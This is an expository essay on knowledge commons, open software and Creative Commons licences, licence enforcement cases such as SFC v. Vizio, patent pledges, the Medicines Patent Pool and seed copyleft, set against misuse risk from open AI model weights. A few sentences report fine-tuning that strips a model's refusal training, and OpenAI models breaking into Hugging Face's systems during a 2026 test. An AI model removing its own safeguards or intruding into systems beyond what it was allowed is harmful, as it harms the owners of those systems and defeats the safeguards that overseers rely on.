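# Commons licences, open release and misuse risk in software, biology and AI models

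## What a commons is and how misuse becomes a problem for it

A knowledge commons is information or technology that a group shares under agreed rules, which may limit who belongs to the group. Free software is the best-known example, and people share patents, genetic data, laboratory materials and AI models in similar ways. Many of these projects publish their work under an open licence, a standing public permission to use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose, including harmful ones. A program that checks a company's network for weaknesses will find the same weaknesses for an intruder. The genome of a dangerous virus helps vaccine developers and might also help someone who wants to make the virus. Technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual use.

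Programmers and biologists have argued for decades about how much of such material to share. AI developers joined the argument more recently, when they began putting capable models online for anyone to download.

### Members and strangers

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin illustrated the problem of the commons with herders who share a pasture. Each herder gets the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so each keeps adding animals until the grass runs out. Hardin saw two remedies, private ownership and government control. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had found a third remedy by writing and enforcing their own rules.

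Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, trace Hardin's mistake to the phrase "open to all". A pasture open to all is under an open access regime, where nobody has the legal right to exclude anyone. Under common property, by contrast, the members of a defined group hold a bundle of rights. Hess and Ostrom count five: to enter, to take something away, to manage the resource, to decide who else may use it, and to sell those powers. Most working commons have all of these except the right to sell. The right that matters for misuse is the right to decide who else may use the resource, and when nobody holds it, the resource is open access.

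Ostrom's fieldwork identified eight features that lasting commons tended to have and failed ones lacked. They include clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, monitoring of members' behaviour, and penalties that start small and grow. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, warn that these findings come from small, homogeneous systems and may not apply to something as large as knowledge. Another difficulty is that monitoring and penalties require someone to know who the users are.

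Later scholars adapted Ostrom's method to information. In *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017) define a commons as institutionalised sharing among members of a community and observe that such communities usually limit who contributes to the pool, who may use it, or how. Their cases include Wikipedia, patent pools and research consortia on rare diseases.

Many lawyers instead use "commons" for anything that everyone may enjoy without permission. Benkler, in *Commons Unmodified*, objects that Ostrom's focus on limited-membership groups overshadowed the study of how property and commons interact throughout ordinary market economies. That is a reasonable criticism of a research agenda, but the distinction between limited-membership commons and open access is still useful here, because only a group with members can refuse or expel someone.

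The word "open" covers both commons with members and open access. GISAID, a database of virus sequences, is a commons with members because it shares the sequences only with registered users who have accepted its terms. Most of the Qwen language models from the Chinese company Alibaba are open access, because their licence lets anyone download and use them and Alibaba keeps no list of members from which it could remove a user.

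Sustaining the Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* distinguishes open access works from the organisations that produce them, which a community can run as a commons. Free software usually fits this description. The maintainers protect the quality of the code by deciding whose changes go into it, and they can exclude a contributor who behaves badly, but they don't restrict who uses the finished code or for what. Even the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute changed versions to pass on the same freedoms, lets anyone run the program for any purpose.

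### Why a copy is unlike a cow

Economists sort goods by two properties: whether one person's use leaves less for others, and how hard it is to keep people out. Pastures and ideas are both hard to fence off, but only a pasture can be exhausted. In a line Levine quotes, Thomas Jefferson wrote that whoever receives an idea from him learns something "without lessening mine". Open access ruins a fishery, but it usually increases the benefit from information, because more people can use a result without depleting it.

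Hess and Ostrom distinguish an idea from the artifact that carries it (a book, a file) and from the facility that stores the artifact (a library, a website). People can guard an artifact or lock a facility, but they can restrict access to an idea only by keeping it secret. Strandburg and colleagues point out that a person who has learned something may be unable to get rid of the knowledge.

Digital files are almost like ideas in this respect, because they are so easy to copy. The clearest case is an AI model, which consists mostly of weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its developer has also published the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, treats such a release as irreversible because websites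 can stop offering the file, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. In 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to unofficial sites that carried its Llama model, but gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024).

People who hold a copy of a model can also change it by fine-tuning, which is further training that alters how the model behaves and needs far less computing power than building one from scratch. Developers use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, but it can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Defenders benefit from having their own copy too. Reed Smith's *Who’s liable if your AI model generates infringing content?* recounts that OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging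 Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a test in 2026, and that Hugging Face investigated the break-in with an open-weight model on its own machines. Both the benefits and the risks grow as freely downloadable models improve, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

Misuse therefore poses a different problem from overgrazing. Herders who ruin a pasture ruin it for themselves, which gives them a reason to watch one another. A criminal who uses a published program doesn't damage the program, but harms people outside the project who had no say in its rules. Hess and Ostrom list enclosure (private owners fencing off what was shared), pollution and failure to last as typical threats to a knowledge commons, all of which are threats to the resource or its users. Strandburg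 and colleagues include harm to outsiders, but only as a question for case studies to address. The theory explains why open access leaves nobody in charge of misuse, but it offers much less guidance on what works against it.

### What the law lets an owner control

Anyone who wants to attach conditions to shared technology needs a legal basis for them. Copyright covers the particular expression of a work, such as the text of a program, and arises automatically when a person creates it. It does not cover the ideas, facts or methods in the work, so a rival may study a program and write a new one that does the same job. A patent restricts the use of an invention for a limited term, generally twenty years from the application. A government office grants it, and in return the inventor must describe the invention publicly, which spreads the knowledge. A contract binds only the people who agree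 to it. The public domain is everything that no copyright or patent covers, either because the right has expired or because the law never granted one.

These rights fit some objects much better than others.

| | Copyright | Patent | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software code | Yes, if a human wrote it | Sometimes, for a method that the code carries out | Yes |
| Invention | Only in the written description | Yes, if an office grants one | Yes |
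| Plasmid (a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into cells) | Doubtful | Sometimes, for an engineered sequence or its use | Yes, usually a material transfer agreement between laboratories |
| Database | Only in a creative selection or arrangement; the EU adds a separate right | Not in the data as such | Yes |
| Model weights | Doubtful | Perhaps for a training method, hardly for the numbers | Yes, against people who agreed to the terms |

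A plasmid is in one way easier to control than the rest, because it is a physical thing that somebody has to decide to mail. The United States has no separate database right, but the EU gives EU-based makers who invest substantially in a database fifteen years of protection against anyone who extracts or reuses a substantial part of it.

AI releases are awkward to license because they bundle several of these objects. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes their licensing as a layered question, with code, data and weights each following a different legal logic. The small program that runs a model is ordinary software. The weights are the valuable part, and Henderson and Lemley argue that US copyright probably does not cover them. The individual numbers are set by an automated process rather than a person. They are also functional, more like a procedure than a text, and copyright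 excludes procedures. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a string of digits that no human reads, but Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because it is a translation of something a programmer wrote. That distinction seems right, though *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no settled precedent as of August 2026.

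A copyright licence works because copying without it would be unlawful. If there is no copyright, the licensor must rely on contract, which does not bind someone who gets the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms. Some US courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright leaves free. Some ordinary code may lack copyright too, because AI models now write so much of it and the US Copyright Office will not register work that a machine produces without creative human input.

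The EU database right may also give European developers a way to act against people who never signed a contract. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* argues that the right could cover weights. EU law defines a database broadly enough to include collections of numbers, and the EU's top court has accepted a topographical map as one. But the right rewards investment in collecting material that already exists, and training creates the weights. The article answers that training only organises information already present in the data, which is an ingenious but rather strained argument.

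A model file may also contain copies of other people's copyrighted work. The UK High Court found no such copies in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and rejected a photo agency's claim over its distribution (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Within days, a Munich court held that a work fixed in a model's weights counts as a reproduction (The Decoder, *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*). So in Germany, a songwriter or photographer might be able to stop the distribution of a model even though its developer has no clear right to do so.

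### Five places to stop a misuser

Law is only one way to limit misuse. People can intervene at five points between the person who makes something and the person who uses it to do harm.

1. The licence can forbid named uses, such as surveillance or weapons. This costs the publisher very little, but it deters only people who worry about being sued, and it needs one of the rights above behind it.
2. The host, meaning the website that stores the files, can take them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Determined ones look for a copy elsewhere.
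3. The decision to publish comes before any public copy exists. Authors, journals and developers can withhold a work, leave out part of it, or release it in stages to larger and larger groups. Much here depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it.
4. The conditions of access can limit a work to people who have identified themselves and accepted terms, often with a record of what they do. An AI company that keeps the weights on its own computers and answers requests over the internet can log those requests and close an account.
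5. A later checkpoint is a step that a misuser must still pass after obtaining open information. Companies that make DNA to order, for instance, can screen both the sequence and the customer. Software offers fewer such steps, since a program needs only a computer to run on.

People disagree about how much to rely on each point. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limits on publishing AI models miss much of the danger, because researchers have also removed the safeguards of closed models by using fine-tuning services sold by the models' owners. It proposes addressing each threat at the layer of governance that suits it best. However, a company that sells fine-tuning can monitor its customers and cut them off, which the publisher of a downloadable model cannot do. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that someone knows which layer suits which threat.

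Restrictions also affect people who mean no harm. Hess and Ostrom recall that a vast amount of government information disappeared from the internet after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and nobody put it back. Henderson and Lemley complain that AI companies' terms of use discourage honest research into the models' flaws. A registration form may turn away a hundred students while stopping one poisoner or none. People in software and biology have tried all five points of control, some for decades. We need to know which have worked, against what kind of misuse, and how much they have hindered legitimate users.

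## How open software licences work and why they allow any use

A licence can easily forbid harmful uses, but the people who wrote the main open software licences decided against it. Their licences do contain conditions that courts enforce, but these apply whatever the user's purpose. They concern credit and source code, which is the human-readable text that programmers need in order to change a program.

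### A permission with conditions

Because copyright arises automatically, nobody may copy, change or distribute a program without its author's permission. This applies even to code that the author has posted on a public website. If the code has no licence, anyone can read it, but a company that builds it into a product infringes the copyright.

The owner grants an open licence by including a legal text with the code. Nobody has to sign or apply for it. Under section 5 of GPLv2 (1991), users are free to reject the licence, but nothing else gives them permission to change or distribute the program. A company that ships the program in a product must therefore either accept the conditions or admit that it had no right to ship it.

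If a user breaks a condition, the permission ends and any further copying infringes copyright. The owner can then ask a court for damages and an order to stop. Under GPLv2, the permission ends automatically at the first breach, which is harsh on a company that has made a clerical mistake. GPLv3, released in 2007, restores the permission if a first-time offender fixes the problem within 30 days of hearing from the owner. People who got their copies from the offender still keep their permission, because each recipient's licence comes directly from the original owner.

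Owners can therefore do very little about copies already in circulation. They can publish the next version on stricter terms, but people who comply with the old licence may keep using and sharing the old version.

### One program, four licences

Suppose a company takes a free program for managing hospital appointments, adds a feature and sells the result as a download. Later it stops selling copies and instead runs the program on its own computers, charging hospitals to use it through a web browser. The company's obligations to others depend on the original program's licence.

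| Licence | The company sells copies | The company runs a service |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | It must keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It can keep its own code secret. | It owes nothing. |
| Apache 2.0 | As under MIT, and it must mark the files it changed. | It owes nothing. |
| GPL | It must give buyers the source code of the whole modified program, under the GPL. | It owes nothing. |
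| AGPL | As under the GPL. | It must offer the source code of its modified version to everyone who uses the service. |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences, which require little more than that users keep the copyright and licence notices. The MIT licence has fewer than 200 words. Apache 2.0 is much longer, mainly because it deals with patents. Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes code gives users permission under any of their patents that cover the contribution, so contributors can't add a patented method and later demand royalties for it. A user who sues someone for patent infringement over the program loses that permission.

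The GPL's requirement to pass on the same freedoms is called copyleft. A company may charge whatever it likes for a copy of a GPL program, but its customers may give copies away. Copyleft applies only to distribution, and hospital staff who use a program through a browser never receive a copy. This became a large gap in the GPL as more software moved online. The AGPL closes it by extending the requirement to anyone who modifies a program and lets others use it over a network.

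Even the AGPL requires nothing from people who change a program and keep it to themselves. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes both licences, insists that people should be able to make private changes without telling anyone. Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, tests licences against an imagined dissident who wants to share a modified program with friends without the government finding out. A licence that required the dissident to report the changes to the original author would fail the test. The same rule protects a criminal who adapts a program in private. Even copyleft licences, the most demanding kind of open licence, create no record of who uses a program or for what.

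### Creative Commons licences for papers

Open-access papers are papers that anyone can read online without paying. Most of them carry a licence from Creative Commons, an American non-profit that has published standard licences for texts, images and music since 2002. Authors choose among six, which combine four conditions:

- BY requires users to credit the author.
- SA ("share alike") is a form of copyleft. It requires adapted versions to carry the same licence.
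- NC forbids commercial use.
- ND ("no derivatives") forbids sharing adapted versions.

CC BY and CC BY-SA are open licences. CC0, with which authors give up their copyright as far as the law allows, is in effect open too. The other four licences contain NC, ND or both, and are not open because they rule out some purposes or some changes. A paper can therefore be open access without having an open licence. The Budapest declaration of 2002, which popularised the term "open access", called for papers to be free to use for any lawful purpose, not just free to read.

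The NC condition hardly affects misuse, because it restricts only commercial use and a terrorist usually isn't after money. More importantly, the licence covers only the text and pictures of a paper, not the methods in it. A reader who learns a laboratory technique from a CC BY-NC-ND paper may use it, even commercially, unless it is patented. For a dangerous scientific result, the decision to publish therefore matters far more than the choice of licence.

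### Why the rules exclude use restrictions

Two organisations decide, in practice, what counts as free or open software. One of them, the Free Software Foundation, which the programmer Richard Stallman founded in 1985, defines free software by four freedoms. The first, called freedom zero, is the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose. The others are the freedoms to study and change the program, to pass on copies, and to distribute changed versions. Software whose licence forbids military use is not free under this definition, even if the licence grants the other three freedoms, because it denies freedom zero.

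The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, approves licences that meet the ten criteria of its Open Source Definition. The programmer Bruce Perens had drafted most of the definition a year earlier as guidelines for Debian. Criterion 5 bars licences from discriminating against any person or group. Criterion 6 bars them from restricting use of the program in a particular field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The Initiative's commentary explains that criterion 6 was mainly meant to stop licences from shutting out commercial users, so its drafters were thinking more about companies than about weapons or surveillance.

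Perens discussed political restrictions in a 1999 essay on the Open Source Definition. The University of California, Berkeley, had released an electronic design program under a licence that excluded the South African police. Perens called the sentiment laudable in the time of apartheid, but the clause remained after apartheid ended, and people who had built on the program still had to pass the restriction on in their own versions. He added that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group must be equally able to use open source software, and that such arguments belonged in Congress rather than in licences.

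The Berkeley clause shows how a restriction can remain after the reason for it has gone. It is weaker evidence about whether restrictions work, because Perens did not say whether the clause ever hindered the police while apartheid lasted.

The practical case against restrictions on use is that they accumulate when programmers combine packages. A modern program may contain hundreds of packages by different authors. If one author forbade military use, another forbade factory farming and a third forbade gambling, anyone who combined their packages would have to obey all three bans. Stallman argued in a 2012 essay, *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them*, that if an operating system were assembled from such parts, nobody could count on it for any purpose.

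Copyleft makes the difficulty worse. People who distribute a GPL program may not add further restrictions, so they cannot lawfully distribute a combination of its code and code that carries a ban on some use. Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) describes a trick some vendors used in the late 1990s. They supplied a copy of GPLv2 with a program, then prohibited commercial modification and redistribution in a second file. Users who noticed the second file had to follow the stricter reading and find or write another program. A clause in GPLv3 lets recipients remove such an added restriction.

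Legal certainty was another reason to allow any use. A company's lawyers can approve the MIT licence once and let their programmers use anything that carries it. If a licence forbade "harm", they would have to examine each project and guess how a judge, or an author with strong opinions, would interpret the word. People also distrusted giving authors the power to decide which uses are acceptable, because software crosses borders and a use that seems wicked to a programmer in California may be legal and popular where the user lives.

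These arguments are convincing against vague clauses and clauses on contested questions, but less so against a narrow ban on something almost everyone condemns, such as making a biological weapon. Such a ban would rarely affect honest users, though it would still conflict with the GPL. Its weakness is that criminal law already forbids the same act, and the ban would be aimed at people whom that law has failed to deter. Some developers have written licences with use restrictions anyway.

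### How owners enforce the conditions

For a long time it was unclear whether American courts would treat a breach of an open licence as copyright infringement or only as a breach of contract. The difference matters because a breach of contract usually entitles the copyright holder only to compensation for lost money, and people who give their work away have seldom lost any. With an infringement claim, they can also ask the court to stop the copying.

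*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) settled the point for most purposes. Robert Jacobsen, a physicist in Berkeley, ran a volunteer project that wrote software for controlling model trains, and he published the software under the Artistic License, an early open licence. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product. It left out the authors' names and copyright notices and did not explain how it had changed the files, though the licence required all three.

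The trial judge thought the licence's permission was so broad that breaking its terms could only be a breach of contract. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user did certain things, and under California law those words normally create a condition. Someone who copies the code without meeting a condition is outside the permission and infringes the copyright. The court also accepted that authors who charge nothing can have economic interests, since credit brings them users, reputation and improvements to their code.

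After Jacobsen won the argument, the case went back to the trial judge, who refused him an injunction for lack of evidence of actual harm. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

Jacobsen sued as the copyright owner. The plaintiffs in every earlier American case over GPLv2 did too, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026). The leading current case is about whether an ordinary customer can also sue.

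### The Vizio case

In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that supports free software projects, bought a Vizio television that runs on Linux, a free operating system kernel licensed under GPLv2. Under that licence, a company that ships a program in ready-to-run form must either supply the source code with it or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to give the code to "any third party". The Conservancy asked for the code. Vizio sent several versions over the years, all incomplete or unusable, according to heise online's *TV Software*.

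In October 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio in a California state court. It claimed no copyright in the software. It argued that the GPL is also a contract between Vizio and the programmers, and that people who buy a television are third-party beneficiaries, meaning people whom the parties intended to benefit and who can therefore enforce the contract. The Conservancy wants the code so that it can build a system for the televisions that does not track viewing habits.

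Vizio replied that the GPL is purely a copyright licence, which would mean that only the programmers could sue, and only in federal court. A federal judge rejected the argument in 2022 and sent the case back to the state court. In December 2023 the state court also let the contract claim go forward (DLA Piper, 2024).

On 4 December 2025, Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling that Vizio had to provide the complete source code of the copyleft software in the television. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) noted that such rulings are not final and only indicate which way a judge is leaning before the hearing.

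Less than three weeks later, the judge decided a narrower question in Vizio's favour. GPLv2 defines source code to include "the scripts used to control compilation and installation", and the parties disagreed about what "installation" required. In the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), the judge held that Vizio must supply code that others can obtain, modify and use in other applications, but need not let them reinstall the software on the television with everything still working. The judge reasoned that the drafters could easily have written that requirement into the licence if they had wanted it.

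GPLv3 does require sellers of consumer products to provide whatever keys or other information a buyer needs to install a modified version, as DLA Piper points out. But GPLv3 did not apply to the software in dispute.

The Software Freedom Conservancy called the December order irrelevant in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025). It said it had never expected Vizio's own television software to keep working after a buyer installs a modified system, just as it would not expect Microsoft Word to keep working after someone installs Linux on a laptop. This is only partly persuasive, because in an earlier written answer the Conservancy had asked for files that a person of ordinary skill could install on the same device "such that all features of the original program are retained". Perhaps it meant only the features of the free program, not those of the whole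 television, but the judge could reasonably read the answer more broadly.

Torvalds criticised Vizio for withholding the code and the Conservancy for seeking installation keys. Accounts differ on whether the Conservancy sought the keys. According to heise online, it never did, while DLA Piper describes a long-standing position that the licence implies a duty to provide them.

Under the order, a manufacturer may use cryptography to lock a device so that it accepts no software from the buyer, not even an unmodified copy of what is already there. As heise online observes, buyers who cannot install the code they receive will struggle to find out whether the device really runs it. A company might therefore appear to comply while handing over different code.

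In February 2026 the judge declined to decide whether buyers can sue. Rulings in 2023 had only allowed the claim to proceed, although heise online reported that they gave buyers this right. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that the judge left the question to a jury because the evidence about the licence's intended scope was in dispute. The jury would also consider a simpler argument based on a menu on Vizio's televisions, which allegedly offers the source code on request. The Conservancy says that one of its employees accepted this offer through customer support, but the court found that the parties disagreed about when this happened and who made the request.

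Even a buyer with a right to sue would have to show harm. Baker Botts notes that this could be hard for a non-profit that lost no money, although the court could order Vizio to deliver the code instead of paying damages.

The trial has been delayed repeatedly. It was due to start in January 2026, but *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) reports that the court cancelled a preliminary hearing about an hour before it was scheduled to begin and effectively removed the trial from the calendar, because another jury trial before the same judge had overrun. The court rescheduled the trial for August, according to Baker Botts. In early December 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy listed the case as ongoing, with a trial date of "late 2026". This suggests that the August date passed without a verdict, though the listing gives February as its last update.

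If the Conservancy wins, millions more people would be able to enforce copyleft. Washington (2026), in *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard*, says they could include owners of cars with open-source software in the dashboard. These buyers could demand source code from companies, but they would gain no control over how anyone uses it.

### What unrestricted use is worth

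Companies rely on open software partly because they can use it without asking permission. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) give the best estimate of its value in *The Value of Open Source Software*. They gathered data on the open packages inside companies' products and on public websites, used a standard model to estimate how much work each package would take to write, and priced that work at programmers' wages.

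Writing all the widely used open source packages once would cost about $4.15 billion. Without open source, each company would have to write the packages it uses for itself. That would cost about $8.8 trillion in total, and companies would spend roughly 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. The second total is so much larger because thousands of companies use the same package, which only one group had to write.

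The larger figure probably overstates what the world would lose without open source, because companies would buy many of these programs from one another instead of each writing its own. AI models have also made code much cheaper to produce since the estimate was made. The estimate counts only savings, with no deduction for misuse, and it doesn't show how much of the value depends on allowing every use. A ban on commercial use would destroy most of that value. A ban on weapons work would directly affect far fewer companies, and most of its harm would come from the legal doubts and incompatible licences that Perens and Stallman worried about.

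### What the licence leaves to others

An author who releases software under an open licence gives up only their own right to object, so any use that another law forbids remains illegal. An intruder who breaks into a hospital's network with a GPL program commits a crime in most countries and may owe the hospital compensation, but has not infringed the program's copyright. The author usually does not know who the intruder is, and could not withdraw the permission anyway, because the intruder has complied with the licence's conditions.

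The Open Source Initiative leaves even export controls, which forbid sending certain technology to certain countries, for governments to enforce. Its commentary on criterion 5 allows a licence to remind users that they must obey these laws, but not to make obedience a condition of the licence. The author therefore has no separate claim against a user who breaks them.

It makes sense to divide the work in this way because police and courts can investigate, hear a defence and imprison people, which a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings cannot do. But the arrangement depends on someone being able to identify the misuser and bring them to court. It does little to stop an anonymous attacker, or one whose government refuses to prosecute, so protection against them depends on controls outside the licence.

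## Sharing patents, medicines, seeds and biological materials

An open software licence costs little to grant, and its text comes with the files. People have tried to share inventions, seeds and DNA on similar terms, but they have fewer legal means of doing so.

An inventor has to apply for a patent, usually country by country, and then pay to keep it. In 2018, large companies paid $1,600 to keep an American patent in force four years after the grant and $7,400 at twelve years, according to *Green Technology Diffusion* (Contreras, Hall and Helmers, 2018). A patent is also broader than a copyright, because even someone who invents the same thing independently needs permission to use it. No permission is needed in countries where the owner has no patent.

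Many plasmids, cell lines and seeds are not patented. The laboratory that holds a sample controls it because others have to ask for it, and the laboratory can make them sign a contract first. If a recipient later gives some of the sample to a friend, the friend has not signed that contract.

### Patent pledges

In a patent pledge, an owner publicly promises not to enforce certain patents, often with conditions. The owner keeps the patents and must still pay fees to keep them in force. The Petrie-Flom Center (2025) lists pledges in industries from software to biotechnology, including one that OpenAI made in 2024.

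The Eco-Patent Commons was an attempt to spread environmental technology in this way. IBM launched it in January 2008 with Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony, reasoning that large companies own useful green patents that have little to do with their main business and go unused. Thirteen companies eventually pledged 248 patents covering 94 inventions. Each company promised irrevocably not to enforce its pledged patents against any product or process that saved natural resources, reduced waste or pollution, or otherwise benefited the environment. It could still use them against an outsider who sued it over any patent, or against a member who sued it over an environmental one.

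The pledge therefore depended on the purpose of the use, a condition the Open Source Definition would not allow in a software licence. A factory that used a pledged method without benefiting the environment had no protection.

Hall and Helmers first studied the scheme in 2013. They compared how often later patents cited the pledged patents and similar unpledged ones, since citations are a common way to trace whether inventors are building on a technology. The pledged patents covered green technology, but they attracted fewer citations than the others even before the pledge. The study had little more than three years of data after the pledges, too little to tell whether the pledges had made a difference.

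Contreras and colleagues repeated the comparison with citations up to 2016, the year the scheme closed. The pledged patents received between a quarter and a half fewer citations than the comparison group, depending on the statistical model, and there was no increase after the pledge in any model. The researchers also questioned ten inventors whose patents had cited a pledged one. None knew that the cited patent belonged to the commons, although all ten worked for companies that had joined the scheme. By July 2017, 82% of the pledged patents were no longer active, nearly half of them because the owner had stopped paying the fees.

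Citations miss anyone who used an invention without patenting something new, so the scheme may have done some good that the study could not detect, but probably not much. Several company representatives had expected the users to be in developing countries, but the companies held only a dozen of the patents in Latin America and none in low-income countries. People there could already use the inventions without permission. They lacked practical help, but the scheme offered only a website that listed patents by company.

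The members had also decided not to make users register, for fear of putting them off. As a result, they could not tell whether anyone was using the patents, and some members found it hard to justify further effort to their managers. Misuse was of little concern for technologies such as wastewater treatment, but the members would have had no way to notice it.

The Open COVID Pledge was much larger. It followed a series of patent disputes early in the pandemic. In March 2020, for instance, a company that had bought patents from Theranos, a failed blood-testing firm, sued the makers of a COVID-19 test, then dropped the case after a public outcry. The pledge opened in April, and by mid-June more than thirty organisations had joined, with an estimated 500,000 patents. They let anyone use these for free to diagnose, prevent, contain or treat COVID-19, until January 2023 at the latest. The terms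 also bound anyone who later bought the patents, and a pledger could suspend permission for users who sued it.

*Voluntary Intellectual Property Pledges and COVID-19* rates the amount of technology pledged as high for digital tools, medium for protective equipment and low for vaccines and drugs. Contreras, who wrote the paper and helped to organise the pledge, calls these ratings subjective. Drug companies were probably reluctant mostly because they expected large profits from their patents. They also worried about the quality and safety of products others might make under open licences. The concern is reasonable, because a badly made vaccine can injure people and a pledge gives the patent owner no right to inspect the factory.

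Nobody has measured how much the pledge helped. Contreras is cautiously optimistic and argues that it may have encouraged even innovators who had never heard of it, because fewer owners were enforcing patents in their fields. That is possible, but only if the pledgers would otherwise have sued, and a technology company had little to gain from suing a hospital supplier during a pandemic.

A pledge can also be less permanent than it sounds. In October 2020 the vaccine maker Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making COVID-19 vaccines during the pandemic. In March 2022 it announced an "update" that made the promise perpetual for producers in low-income countries, and that August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, arguing that the pledge no longer bound it. Contreras doubts that Moderna could withdraw the original promise for other producers.

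### The Medicines Patent Pool

The Medicines Patent Pool licenses only manufacturers it has chosen. Unitaid, an international health agency, created it in 2010 to lower the price of patented medicines in poorer countries. Despite its name, it is a clearinghouse. It negotiates a licence with a patent's owner, then grants sublicences to makers of generic drugs, which are cheaper versions of the same medicine. Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026) describe the recipients as qualified manufacturers.

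The sublicences limit where a manufacturer may sell, and some require it to pay royalties. They also set quality standards, typically those of the World Health Organization's prequalification programme or of a strict national regulator. A company that sells substandard pills, or ships any pills to a country its sublicence doesn't cover, can lose the sublicence. The patent owner can therefore allow cheap copies in Kenya without losing sales in Germany.

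A recent example is cabotegravir, a long-acting injectable HIV drug from ViiV Healthcare. ViiV first licensed it through the Medicines Patent Pool in 2022 for preventing infection, and in July 2025 extended the licence to treatment in combination with another drug. According to the pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the agreement covers 133 countries, including all low-income countries and all of sub-Saharan Africa. The main drawback of limiting the territory is that patients elsewhere may still have to pay the original manufacturer's price.

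Manufacturers with sublicences supplied 62 billion doses between 2010 and 2025. The pool publishes two estimates of the benefit, which answer very different questions.

| | If the medicines had not been available at all | If they had been available, but without the pool's licences |
|---|---|---|
| Extra years of patient treatment | 168 million | 6.7 million |
| Deaths averted | 2.2 million | 62,000 |

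The right-hand column better measures what the licences achieved, because some patients would have received the same drugs anyway, perhaps at a higher price. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Impact* page similarly distinguishes the $2.6 billion that governments and other buyers actually saved from the $12 billion they would have had to spend on the same quantity of medicines without the licences. They might never have bought that much.

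These estimates are the pool's own and depend on guesses about what drug companies would have done without it. But the method appeared in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2021, and even the smaller figures are impressive for an organisation with fewer than fifty staff. Patent pledges have no comparable evidence to support them.

The pool also trains manufacturers, which the Eco-Patent Commons never did. It runs a programme with the World Health Organization to spread mRNA vaccine technology, and 13 manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries have received training. At least three have finished transferring the technology to their own facilities. A patent licence would have been of little use to them without this training.

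### Copyleft for living things

Neither the pledges nor the pool had a copyleft condition for people who improved a technology. Two groups in agriculture tried to add one.

CAMBIA, a non-profit institute in Australia, started its Biological Open Source initiative (BiOS) in the mid-2000s. Its founder explains in *Science as Social Enterprise* that small local companies could tackle many problems in farming and health if innovation cost less. CAMBIA owned patents on methods for putting genes into plants. A company that signed the BiOS licence could use these methods and sell the resulting crops. In return, it could not enforce patents on improvements to the methods against other signatories, and it had to share data on the methods' safety. This unusual duty to share safety data would have helped a company that wanted to avoid accidents, but it did not hinder anyone who intended harm.

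It was unclear at the time whether this counted as open source. In *Biological Open Source*, a 2006 thread on an Open Source Initiative mailing list, a participant asked whether CAMBIA was granting every possible freedom or holding something back. In Ostrom's terms, BiOS was closer to a commons with members than to open access, because the improvements were available only to those who signed. It also had the weaknesses of patents, which cost CAMBIA money, expired, and had no force in countries where it had not obtained them. Public data on how many improvements the licensees shared are hard to find.

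The Open Source Seed Initiative, a group of American plant breeders, farmers and small seed companies, spent nearly two years working on a legally enforceable copyleft licence for seeds before giving up. Kloppenburg, one of its coordinators, explains in *The unexpected outcome of the Open Source Seed Initiative's licensing debate* (2014) that the group wrote a defensible licence, but it was too complicated for people to pass on in practice. Some allies, mainly in poorer countries, also objected in principle to using the legal tools of the companies they opposed.

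People would not pass on such a licence because doing so with seeds is cumbersome. A programmer who copies a folder of code usually copies the licence too, but a gardener who gives a neighbour an envelope of saved tomato seeds would have to include several pages of contract, and the neighbour would have to agree to them. Everyone who later shared the seeds would have to pass on the same terms, including breeders who had crossed the tomato with other varieties.

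The Open Source Seed Initiative printed a short pledge on its seed packets. Anyone who opens a packet promises not to restrict others' use of the seeds or their descendants, by patent or otherwise, and to include the same pledge when passing them on. *OSSI FAQS* (2024) describes this as a form of copyleft.

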